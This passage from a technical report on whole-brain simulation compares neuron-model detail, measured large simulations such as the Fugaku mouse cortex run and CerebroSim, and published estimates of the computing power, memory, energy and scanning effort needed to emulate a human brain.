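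Dong Song makes a narrower argument for simpler models. Song thinks that the ion channels in the Hodgkin-Huxley model have highly redundant effects, so fewer equations could reproduce the same behaviour. This supports simplifying the model of spike generation, but it does not show that modellers can ignore the dendrites or use the simplest integrate-and-fire neuron. Izhikevich, whose own two-variable model simplifies spike generation, advised against the basic integrate-and-fire model because it cannot reproduce even fundamental behaviours of cortical neurons.

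From his experience with OpenWorm, Larson thought very simplified neurons were unlikely to be enough. Druckmann doubted that even the usual detailed models are adequate, since they also simplify a lot. He noted that dendritic effects are stronger when inputs arrive close together in time and place, and there is evidence that real synapses are clustered this way. The random, evenly spread inputs that Beniaguev and colleagues used may therefore understate what dendrites do.

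De Schutter said many common simplifications have no solid scientific basis and persist because modellers are used to them. He favoured studying the underlying mechanisms in detail, partly because this may eventually show what modellers can safely leave out. On this view, a detailed model is useful even if the final simulation is simple.

Evolution provides arguments on both sides. Two of Carlsmith's experts reasoned that the first neurons probably did something very simple, and that evolution would more readily recombine simple neurons than build complicated computation into each one. Human neurons do not look very different from those of simple animals. De Schutter answered that evolution works by adding complexity, and that the brain's complexity exists for good reasons.

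The popularity of simple models in research is weak evidence about how much detail a brain simulation needs. A neuroscientist may choose a simple model because it is easy to understand, fit and run, while believing that a complete simulation would need more detail. Several experts also admitted that opinions on the subject, including their own, can come from gut feeling, training, or wanting their own research to be important.

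Carlsmith concluded that modelling every cell as a Hodgkin-Huxley point neuron would probably be more than enough to perform the brain's tasks. If the goal is to reproduce a particular brain, the integrate-and-fire model's poor score on the layer 5 cell is more relevant.

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test of the case for complexity. Researchers could use the seven-layer network to work out how to make a single cortical neuron perform a difficult task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and then test whether the neuron can do it. Success would be strong evidence that one neuron does far more than a point model allows. Christiano was very sceptical that a single biological neuron could do it.

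## What large brain simulations have cost

Two graphics processors could simulate 86 billion neurons in real time, according to the estimate in the first section. The Fudan University run mentioned there used 14,012 processors and took two minutes for each simulated second. That is 1.7 million processor-seconds per simulated second, compared with two in the estimate. Much of the gap is due to synapses, which the estimate left out. The fifth premise, that the computation per neuron times the number of neurons is within reach of real machines, therefore needs to be tested against measured runs.

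### Detailed neurons: a mouse cortex

*Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation*, by Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues (November 2025), presents one of the largest simulations of detailed neurons. It models the whole cortex of a mouse, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected brain regions. The Allen Institute in Seattle supplied the biological data, and the model ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer made up of 158,976 separate computers, called nodes.

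Anton Arkhipov, who led the institute's part of the work, told GeekWire that each neuron is a tree of hundreds of compartments. The neurons also have 15 types of ion channel and a changing calcium concentration, according to a press release from the University of Electro-Communications (2025), *世界で最も精緻な仮想脳シミュレーションの一つが脳研究のあり方を変えようとする*.

The full-scale run took no more than 32 seconds for each simulated second, a slowdown factor of 32. Arkhipov called this impressive, since much smaller models with similar detail often run thousands of times slower than real time. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, cite the run as using 145,728 nodes at an estimated 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The cost per neuron is then

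7.31 × 10^15 × 32 / 9,000,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^10 FLOPs per simulated second

This figure is uncertain because the FLOP/s value is an estimate, 32 seconds is an upper limit, and some accounts put the number of neurons closer to 10 million, which would lower the result to 2.3 × 10^10. The calculation also assumes that the slowdown and the FLOP/s value describe the same run. If they do, the true value probably lies between 2 and 3 × 10^10; otherwise, the figure could be off by a larger factor.

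The result is close to the 2.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s that the earlier operation count gave for a cell with 639 compartments. However, that count assumed ion channels throughout the dendrites. In this model, the main ion channels are around the cell body, according to *Specifications and Limitations*, the documentation for Neulite, the simulator that ran it. Compartments without those channels should need far fewer operations, so a count for this model should be lower than the result. The program may do extra arithmetic in every compartment, or take shorter steps than the count assumed.

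The documentation also lists several simplifications:

- A short artificial axon replaces each cell's real one.
- There is one type of synapse, whose conductance rises and fades along a fixed curve.
- The program chooses the positions of synapses on the dendrites at random, within the rules for which cells connect.
- The only outside input is a constant current.

With these neurons, the model cannot reproduce the NMDA spikes described earlier, because its synapses do not respond to voltage. It probably also lacks the calcium spikes that Hay and colleagues' cell produces in its upper dendrite. Arkhipov said the model also omits plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. He cautioned that a successful run does not prove that the model is correct or complete.

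The low slowdown factor depends on the size of the machine. Fugaku has about 48 cores per node, so each core simulated only about 1.3 neurons, yet each simulated second still took 32 seconds to run. Using many more cores would mean splitting single cells between them, which increases speed only to a limited extent. Simulating one minute of resting activity in a mouse's cortex took about half an hour on nine-tenths of Fugaku, one of the world's fastest computers.

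On an ordinary cluster, such models run much more slowly. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, cite a detailed model of the rat's primary somatosensory cortex, the region that handles touch. Simulating 10 minutes of its activity took about six days on clusters with 120 processors, or about 860 times longer than real time. At that rate, simulating a full day of activity would take more than two years.

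Arkhipov also said that a model of a macaque's whole brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, though it could still run very slowly. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of brain activity would take about six hours.

### Point neurons: from a mouse to a human brain

Simulations of point neurons reached the size of a mouse's cortex much earlier. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes several runs with IBM's C2 simulator. A mouse-scale model with 8 million neurons and 6,300 synapses per neuron ran on 4,096 processors and took 10 seconds to simulate one second. A rat-scale model with 58 million neurons took 65 seconds. A later model of the cat's visual cortex had 1.6 billion neurons and ran on 147,456 processors with 144 terabytes of memory.

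The cat model ran slower than real time by a factor of about 643 times the average firing rate in spikes per second. At 0.1 spikes per second, it would run about 64 times slower than real time, and at 10, about 6,400 times slower. Slowdown factors for point-neuron simulations are therefore hard to compare unless the firing rates are known. Benchmark networks often fire faster than a real brain probably does, which makes them slower to simulate.

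A more recent model covers 32 areas of the macaque cortex involved in vision, each represented by a patch of 1 square millimetre. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, ran its 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses on 32 graphics processors. Each second of simulated activity took an average of 15 seconds to compute. This excludes the time to build the network, which they cut from 686 seconds to 56 by building it directly in the processors' memory.

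Golosio and colleagues also ran a random network of 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 graphics processors. They project that JUPITER, a new European supercomputer, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the scale of the human cortex. They made such projections by having four processes on a single node each build its share of a larger network, then measuring the memory used and the construction time. No spikes travelled through these partial networks, so the method shows whether a network would fit in memory but not how fast it would run.

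Two groups have run point-neuron models with as many neurons as a human brain. Lu and colleagues at Fudan published the first, the Digital Brain, in 2024. It has 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron, roughly half the lowest estimate Carlsmith uses. According to Golosio and colleagues, its software does not store information about individual synapses.

The second, CerebroSim, has 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Feng and colleagues ran it on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, at a sustained 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s. They used brain scans to divide the brain into about 20,000 small volumes, called voxels, and to set how many neurons each voxel has and how strongly the voxels connect. The scans do not show individual connections, so the program chooses them at random, along with their strengths and delays. Random background input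 represents signals from outside the network.

The main figures for these runs are:

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Sustained FLOP/s | Slowdown factor | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex, detailed neurons | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | 7.31 × 10^15 (estimate) | 32 | Learning, neuromodulators, most dendritic channels |
| Macaque visual areas, point neurons | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 32 graphics processors | – | 15 | Dendrites, most of each area |
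| Digital Brain, point neurons | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | – | 120 | Dendrites, at least half the synapses |
| CerebroSim, point neurons | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | 24.44 × 10^15 | Not reported | Dendrites, learning, measured wiring |

Feng and colleagues give the computing time of their runs, about 2,900 seconds, but not how much brain activity the runs simulated. The total arithmetic comes to about 7 × 10^19 FLOPs, or 8 × 10^8 per neuron. What this means per simulated second depends on the missing number:

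| If the run simulated | Slowdown factor | FLOPs per neuron per simulated second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2,900 | 8 × 10^8 |
| 10 seconds | 290 | 8 × 10^7 |
| 100 seconds | 29 | 8 × 10^6 |

The run would need to have simulated about 24 seconds to match the Digital Brain's speed. Even if it ran in real time, which is unlikely, it used about 280,000 FLOPs per neuron per simulated second, more than 50 times Izhikevich's count for an integrate-and-fire neuron. That count leaves out the synapses and random input that a real program also handles, and a real program may take shorter time steps.

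These runs support the fifth premise for point-neuron models. A computer can hold and run as many point neurons as the human brain has, with a number of synapses at the low end of current estimates. There is much less evidence that these models behave like brains. Feng and colleagues compare an epileptic and a normal version of their network by plotting the spikes of 5,638 neurons, and they acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and brain-scan signals.

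### Updating neurons and synapses

Most large simulations of point neurons update every neuron at every time step, whether or not anything has happened to it. This is called clock-driven simulation. But for synapses they use the shortcut mentioned earlier, updating each one only when a spike arrives, which is called event-driven simulation.

With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, updating 100 trillion synapses at every step would take 10^18 updates per simulated second. If neurons fire between 0.1 and 1 times a second, only 10^13 to 10^14 spikes arrive at synapses in that time, so event-driven updates reduce the number of synapse updates by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. The 86 billion neurons, which are still updated at every step, then need more updates than the synapses, about 8.6 × 10^14 per simulated second.

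However, the neuron updates suit a computer much better. The program can store the voltages side by side in memory and apply the same few operations to all of them, so each processor reads its data in order and keeps its arithmetic units busy. The synapse updates depend on which neurons happen to fire. When a neuron's targets are on several nodes, delivering its spike takes these steps:

1. The node that holds the neuron looks up which other nodes hold its targets.
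2. It sends each of them a short message with a number that identifies the neuron.
3. Each receiving node uses the number to find that neuron's list of synapses.
4. For each synapse, the node adds the synaptic weight to the target neuron's input, at the time step when the spike is due to arrive.

The last step usually takes only one or two arithmetic operations, but the target neurons are scattered through memory. Feng and colleagues found that memory access is the main limit on delivering spikes to synapses within a node. Golosio and colleagues identify the exchange of spikes between nodes as the main bottleneck in large simulations of point neurons.

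Detailed models need much less communication per operation than simpler ones, because each neuron has hundreds of voltages to update at every step and more of the work is arithmetic within the cell. This is one reason the mouse cortex simulation could use so many nodes at once.

### Why most of the arithmetic capacity sits idle

The 18,432 LineShine nodes that CerebroSim used can each perform up to 120.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, for a combined peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The simulation sustained 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 1.1 per cent of that peak. The mouse cortex simulation ran at an estimated 1.8 per cent of the roughly 405 × 10^15 FLOP/s that its share of Fugaku would reach on the benchmark used for the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers.

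Memory speed can account for a figure this low. Each LineShine node has 64 gigabytes of especially fast memory that delivers about 8 × 10^12 bytes per second. The node could perform about 15 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte. If a stored synapse takes up 12 bytes (4 each for its target, weight and delay), the node could perform about 180 FLOPs while reading it, but needs perhaps two to deliver the spike. A program that only delivered spikes would therefore use about 1 per cent of the node's arithmetic capacity.

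Real memory access is often less efficient than this. Processors fetch memory in blocks, so a program that needs only one number must still fetch the whole block. Feng and colleagues therefore store all synapses from the same sending neuron together, keep the synapses in the fast memory, and have the program request the next synapse while it is still processing the current one.

Parallel work within a node creates another delay. Two spikes may reach the same neuron in the same step, and if two threads add to its input at once, one addition can be lost. Many programs prevent this by locking the neuron while one thread updates it, which makes the others wait. CerebroSim instead assigns each neuron to a single thread. Every thread reads all incoming spikes but delivers only those meant for its own neurons.

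The network between the nodes has a similar problem. CerebroSim's messages average 357 bytes, but network links approach their full speed only with packets of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. If sent separately, the messages would use about 4.4 per cent of a link's capacity. Each of the program's nearly 295,000 processes also has to communicate with about 19,000 others on average.

Feng and colleagues reduced the time spent on communication in two ways. Their program sends messages through intermediate nodes and combines those going in the same direction into larger packets. It also uses the time a spike takes to travel along an axon, which averages 76 steps in the model, to deliver most messages while the processors continue with other work. Together with other savings in message handling, these changes made the simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it was with standard communication software.

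Most of the unused arithmetic capacity, however, seems to be lost within each node rather than to communication between nodes. CerebroSim reached only about 1.2 per cent of peak performance on 144 nodes, and using 128 times as many nodes for a network 128 times as large barely lowered this share.

Using more nodes to simulate the same network makes the simulation faster, but not always in proportion. Going from 4,608 to 18,432 nodes made the whole-brain simulation about 3.8 times faster, close to the ideal factor of four. For a network half the size, going from 2,304 to 18,432 nodes made the simulation only 5.7 times faster instead of eight, because each node had too little computation to fill the time spent waiting for messages. A larger computer is therefore more reliably useful for simulating a larger brain than for speeding up the simulation of the same one.

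Small networks can avoid many of these delays. A model published in 2014 of the circuit beneath 1 square millimetre of the cortical surface became a standard benchmark, and within a few years researchers had simulated it in real time and faster.

### Cost per neuron and cost per synapse

The fifth premise estimates the total from the computation per neuron, but for point neurons the number of synapses may be a better guide. One can compare runs by how much of the network one processor could simulate in real time, if the work divided evenly. This is the network's size divided by the number of processors and by the slowdown factor. The table includes Deistler and colleagues' network of 2,000 detailed neurons on one graphics processor, described earlier. Each Fugaku node counts as one processor.

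| Run | Synapses per neuron | Neurons per processor in real time | Synapses per processor in real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex, detailed | 2,900 | 2 | 5,600 |
| Deistler and colleagues, detailed | 500 | 19 | 9,500 |
| Macaque visual areas, point | 5,900 | 8,600 | 50 million |
| Digital Brain, point | 560 | 51,000 | 28 million |

The two point-neuron runs differ by a factor of six in neurons per processor but by a factor of less than two in synapses per processor. The similarity in synapses per processor may be partly luck, because the processors, firing rates and programs all differ. But it fits the explanation above, that the simulations spend most of their time delivering spikes. The Digital Brain handles more neurons per processor largely because it gives each neuron a tenth as many synapses.

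Synapse counts are less useful for the detailed runs, because the amount of computation they need depends more on the number of compartments and channels. The two models differ in both, and in their solvers and hardware.

The table also shows that dendrites add less computing time than the earlier operation counts imply. Those counts differed by a factor of more than a million between detailed and point neurons, but the measured difference on graphics processors is a factor of about 450 to 2,700. Part of the gap arises because Deistler and colleagues' neurons are simpler than the cell behind those counts. A large part of the rest arises because point neurons use so little of a processor's arithmetic capacity that they take much more computing time than their equations suggest.

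### Storing synapses or regenerating them

A simulation has to hold its network in memory before it can run. At 12 bytes per synapse, 100 trillion synapses take up 1.2 petabytes (1.2 million gigabytes), not counting the indexes needed to find them. Feng and colleagues needed at least 4,608 nodes, with about 2.7 petabytes of memory in total, to run their whole-brain model.

Memory is also a problem on graphics processors. In the large random network that Golosio and colleagues ran, each processor had 64 gigabytes for 2.53 billion synapses, so the whole simulation had to fit in about 25 bytes per synapse. They found that synapses take up most of the memory at that scale, while the neurons' own parameters take up a negligible share.

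Some programs avoid storing synapses by recalculating them when needed. Knight and Nowotny (2021), in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*, used this method on graphics processors. It relies on pseudo-random numbers, which look random but come from a fixed rule and a starting value called the seed, so the same seed always produces the same sequence.

A toy example has 16 neurons, numbered 0 to 15. The rule is to multiply the current number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, the rule gives 6, then 1, then 8, so the program connects neuron 7 to those three neurons. The program can then discard the list, because applying the rule again the next time neuron 7 fires gives the same targets. Further numbers in the sequence can set the weights and delays.

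CerebroSim's version forms the seed from the sending neuron's number, the group of connections and several other values. Feng and colleagues tested it on 144 nodes with just under 1 per cent of the brain's regions. A more compact index reduced memory use to 65 per cent of the original, and regenerating the synapses reduced it to 22 per cent. They report a negligible effect on running time, because the processors have so much unused arithmetic capacity. They do not say whether the full-size run used regeneration.

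The method generally works only for synapses that don't change. If learning strengthens the connection from neuron 7 to neuron 6, the rule will still produce the original weight the next time neuron 7 fires, so the program would have to store the change. If most synapses change, it has to store most of the weights. One 4-byte weight for each of 100 trillion synapses takes up 400 terabytes. Some short-term changes are an exception. If a synapse weakens only because its sending neuron has fired recently, the program can keep one record of that neuron's recent spikes and use it for all its outgoing synapses.

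Learning would also make spike delivery harder. In many learning rules, a synapse changes both when a spike arrives and when the receiving neuron fires. A program that groups synapses by their sending neuron can find a cell's outgoing connections quickly, but its incoming ones are scattered. To update those, it would need either a second index, which takes more memory, or a record of the cell's spikes so that it can apply the changes later. If neurons also grow and lose connections, the program has to add and remove synapses during the run. Golosio and colleagues note that a method for this exists on a single graphics processor, but leave simulations across many processors to future work.

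Feng and colleagues left out learning partly because they think there is too little biological evidence to set the parameters of plasticity across the whole brain. Keeping the synapses fixed also saves memory.

A copy of a particular brain has the same difficulty even without learning, because its connections come from measurements and no short rule will reproduce them. Bossard and colleagues cite a model of a fruit fly's brain, built from a map of about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. At 12 bytes per synapse, that network takes up only 0.6 gigabytes. A measured human brain would need petabytes for its synapses, and the program would have to load them from files. According to Golosio and colleagues, modellers currently tend to rebuild the network before each simulation, and large models based on measured connections would benefit from efficient ways to load a complete map.

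Learning also happens over periods that today's large simulations rarely cover. At the Digital Brain's speed, 120 times slower than real time, one month of experience would take about ten years to simulate, even if adding plasticity did not slow the simulation further.

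## Estimates for a whole human brain

Published estimates of the computing power needed to reproduce what a human brain does range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, according to *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by the research group AI Impacts. Much of this range comes from disagreement about what a model has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation for models at many levels of detail, while Carlsmith asked how simple a model could be and still do what the brain does.

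### Levels of detail

In their roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom list 11 levels of detail. For most of them, they multiply the number of items the program has to track by the operations per update and the updates per second:

| Level | What the model includes | Items to track | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 100 | 10^15 |
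| 4 | Firing of single neurons, changing synapses | 10^15 connections | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in compartments | 10^15 compartments | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | 10^18 concentrations | 10,000 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, gene activity | 10^19 concentrations | 10,000 | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10,000 | 10^27 |
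| 9 | Where in the cell the complexes are | 10^21 states | 1,000,000 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Position and motion of every molecule | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 |

Levels 1 and 2 represent mental functions or whole brain regions, and level 11 adds quantum effects. Sandberg and Bostrom give no processing estimate for these three levels.

In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, the consensus was that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6, which require 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s respectively. Two participants were more optimistic about abstract models, and two thought early emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9. The poll is weak evidence about the right level because the workshop's participants were not a representative sample of neuroscientists.

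The figures are also rough. At level 4, 10^15 connections with 10 operations each, updated 1,000 times a second, would require 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith noticed that this is ten times the published total. At the molecular level, the neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated in 2018 that a real-time simulation would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, less than a trillionth of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure.

### A budget for synapses and a budget for firing

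Carlsmith divides a neuron's ordinary signalling into the effect of each spike at a synapse and the process that determines whether the receiving cell fires. He estimates the computation each requires.

For synapses, he starts from the 10^13 to 10^15 spikes that arrive each second. The simplest model adds the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage, which takes one FLOP per spike. He guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. For a higher estimate he allows 100 FLOPs per spike, which would cover a published figure of 40 FLOPs for the rise and fall of the synaptic conductance and leave a margin for anything else he might have missed. His estimate for synapses is therefore 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

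The firing budget depends on the neuron model. Carlsmith gives these examples, for 10^11 neurons:

| Model of each neuron | FLOPs per update | Time step | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' seven-layer network | 10^7 | 1 ms | 10^21 |
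| Hay and colleagues' detailed cell | 10^10 per ms (very loose) | – | 10^24 (very loose) |

He uses the same range for this budget as for the synapse budget, 10^13 to 10^17. The two match even though each neuron has thousands of synapses, because he counts a synapse's computation only when a spike arrives but a neuron's at every time step.

Learning requires additional computation. In an artificial network trained by gradient descent, each learning step includes a backward pass that takes about as much computation as running the network forwards, so learning roughly doubles the total. Three of the experts Carlsmith interviewed favoured estimates in this range. Models in which each synapse has several interacting variables might need 2 to 30 times the computation of models with one, but he is very unsure of that figure. He finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s covers both signalling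 and learning, and that other processes, such as the action of glia, would not add a comparable amount.

Carlsmith also considers estimates that do not depend on a neuron model. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10^9 calculations a second, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. The scaling depends on the retina being typical of the brain, which Carlsmith doubts.

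Another estimate uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Sandberg, using a lower value for the minimum energy, put the limit at 1.6 × 10^22. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain's abilities takes more FLOP/s than this, though he does not consider the argument airtight. The limit applies to the brain's own operations. A program that simulates every molecule would far exceed it, because most of its arithmetic would model molecular motion that the brain does not use to process information.

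Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s is less than 10 per cent. He stresses that he is not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

### Why similar models give different totals

The roadmap's level 4 estimate is 1,000 times Carlsmith's 10^15, although both assume spiking neurons without dendrites. They differ mainly in how often the program updates a synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that it updates all 10^15 synapses 1,000 times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived, which gives 10^18 updates per second. Carlsmith counts only the 10^13 to 10^15 spikes that arrive at synapses each second. Large simulations of point neurons generally update synapses only when spikes arrive, so his count is closer to what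 a real program has to do. It would be too low if synapses change continuously between spikes, as some theories of learning suggest.

Many older estimates also multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate and a few operations per spike. Carlsmith found that they differ mostly in the synapse count and firing rate they assume. Some used 100 spikes a second, far more than the brain's energy supply allows. Because these estimates share a method, their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. If modeling a spike at a synapse takes much more computation than they assume, all of them are too low.

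### Whether every neuron needs the Hodgkin-Huxley equations

Carlsmith calls a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron "overkill" for the brain's tasks, partly because simpler models have succeeded at predicting spikes. He also found little evidence, apart from the seven-layer network, that dendrites add a great deal of computation. He has the impression that many computational neuroscientists with a view on this would agree with him.

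Christiano also reasoned from artificial neural networks. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Engineers can often use a different function, such as an S-shaped curve, and still train a working network. If biological neurons are similar, it may matter only that they respond nonlinearly, not exactly how. Christiano added that it is hard to think of any computation for which the Hodgkin-Huxley equations would be a useful building block and something simpler would not.

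The success of artificial networks is good evidence about performing tasks but only indirect evidence about real neurons, which could be doing something quite different. The Izhikevich model may also save less computation than the table suggests, because Skocik and Long found that it needs about as much as Hodgkin-Huxley to produce accurate results.

Later work has changed the upper part of the table more than the middle. The smallest Branch-ELM that imitates Hay and colleagues' cell needs about 10^7 FLOP/s, or 10^18 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. For a model that must reproduce the spikes of particular cortical cells, 10^18 FLOP/s is a better starting point than the 10^17 for Hodgkin-Huxley point neurons.

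### Checking the highest figures

The earlier operation counts and the Fugaku run provide a check on the top of the table. The last column compares each total with LineShine, the supercomputer that ran CerebroSim. Its 22,680 nodes have a combined peak of 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to Feng and colleagues' figures.

| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons | Time for one simulated second at LineShine's peak |
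|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 1 ms steps | 1.3 × 10^4 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 0.0004 seconds |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 0.02 ms steps | 6 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^17 | 0.2 seconds |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 10^7 | 9 × 10^17 | 0.3 seconds |
| Detailed, 200 compartments (operation count) | 7 × 10^9 | 6 × 10^20 | 4 minutes |
| Detailed, from the Fugaku run | 2.6 × 10^10 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 14 minutes |
| Detailed, Carlsmith's loose estimate | 10^13 | 9 × 10^23 | 3.6 days |

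The Fugaku figure and the operation count agree to within a factor of four, but Carlsmith's estimate of 10^24 is about 400 times higher than the Fugaku figure. He inferred it from how much faster the seven-layer network ran, and that speed-up probably came mostly from more efficient use of the processor rather than from less arithmetic. His estimate is therefore almost certainly too high for this kind of model.

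The roadmap's 10^22 for level 5 is closer, at about 4.5 times the Fugaku figure. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 compartments, or nearly 12,000 per neuron, which is 18 times as many as a brain would have with 639 per neuron. But they also assume 10,000 updates a second, a quarter of the usual number for detailed models. Together, these two differences account for almost the whole gap.

About 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s is thus a reasonable estimate for simulating a human brain with detailed neurons, as long as the simulated neurons resemble those in the mouse model, which omits NMDA spikes and most dendritic channels. Human neurons may also need more compartments than mouse neurons.

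### Current machines and published projections

LineShine's peak is enough for the first three rows of the table, but no large brain simulation has come close to a machine's peak. The mouse cortex simulation ran at an estimated 1.8 per cent of Fugaku's peak. At that share of its own peak, LineShine would need about 12 hours to simulate one second of a detailed human brain, compared with 14 minutes at full peak. The point-neuron rows leave out spike delivery, which takes little arithmetic but most of the running time.

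Sandberg and Bostrom projected when $1 million would buy enough processing power for each level. They used an optimistic trend, in which the power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years, and a cautious one, in which this takes 6.4 years:

| Level | Optimistic trend | Cautious trend |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (spiking neurons) | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 (ion channels and compartments) | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 (chemical concentrations) | 2044 | 2087 |
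| 10 (single molecules) | 2111 | 2201 |

A project with $1 billion would get there 11 years earlier on the optimistic trend and 19 years earlier on the cautious one.

Prices in 2020 show that the optimistic trend was far too fast. It implied that $1 million would buy about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s by then, while the cautious trend implied 3 × 10^14. By Carlsmith's figures, Fugaku provided about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per million dollars, including its development cost, and V100 graphics processors provided about 10^16, not counting the rest of the computer. The optimistic trend also implied that a $1 billion machine could run level 5 by about 2022, but LineShine's peak in 2026 is less than a three-thousandth of the 10^22 FLOP/s required.

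More recent projections also consider biological data. In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends*, Igarashi (2025) examined trends in supercomputing, cell-type classification, connection mapping and brain-activity recording. He estimated that a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain could be feasible around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044, and a human brain probably later than 2044. He wrote that nobody had simulated a whole human brain as of 2024. Lu and colleagues published a model with 86 billion neurons that year, but whether it counts as a whole-brain simulation depends on how much biological detail is required.

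Neuroscientists expect emulation, which is a stricter standard, to take much longer. In *What are memories made of?*, a survey on the physical basis of long-term memory, the median participant gave these years for the first whole brain emulation of each species:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (worm) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
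| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, ask whether the brain's size or its complexity will be the bigger challenge, now that computers are approaching the necessary scale. The researchers behind the mouse cortex model have commented on both. Arkhipov says the run gives them confidence that much larger models are achievable (University of Electro-Communications, *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations*, 2025). But according to GeekWire's article on the run, making such simulations biologically realistic would take much more experimental data and model building.

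### Memory and energy

LineShine has 576 gigabytes of memory per node, or about 13,000 terabytes in total. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a human brain needs 8,000 terabytes at level 4 and 10,000 at level 5, so both would fit. However, the level 5 figure assumes one byte per variable. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, which avoid the rounding bias described earlier, level 5 would need 40,000 terabytes, about three times what LineShine has. Level 6 needs a million terabytes even at one byte per variable.

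Programs can use less memory by doing more arithmetic. Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights of a brain-scale simulation, so his program regenerated the network at every time step. A simulation that copies a particular brain could not use this method, for the reason given in the discussion of CerebroSim.

Energy use is easiest to estimate for point neurons. Benjamin calculated that a graphics processor used about 210 nanojoules for each spike that arrived at a synapse. With 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals a second, simulating a human brain in real time would take 2 to 210 megawatts, compared with 20 watts for the real one. This estimate is probably too low for that hardware, because Benjamin's figure assumes a much higher firing rate. Newer processors would use less energy.

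A detailed model takes far more energy. Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts at full load, so each simulated second of the mouse cortex took roughly a quarter of a megawatt-hour. Scaling by the number of neurons, we estimate that simulating one second of a human brain would take more than 2 gigawatt-hours.

### Scanning a brain and fitting the model

To copy a particular brain, researchers would first have to map it. In the usual method, described by Zanichelli and colleagues, technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image the sections with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate of 10^9 terabytes for the compressed images of a human brain. That is about 77,000 times LineShine's memory, although a program could process the images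 in pieces.

The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's errors. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calculates that a whole brain would take about 300 billion person-hours at that rate, or 150 million working years, but notes that the correction time is falling rapidly as software improves. Scanning looks more manageable, with a peak workforce of 1,500 to 4,000 people to make the equipment and process the tissue. Finishing in three months would take about four times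 as many people and microscopes.

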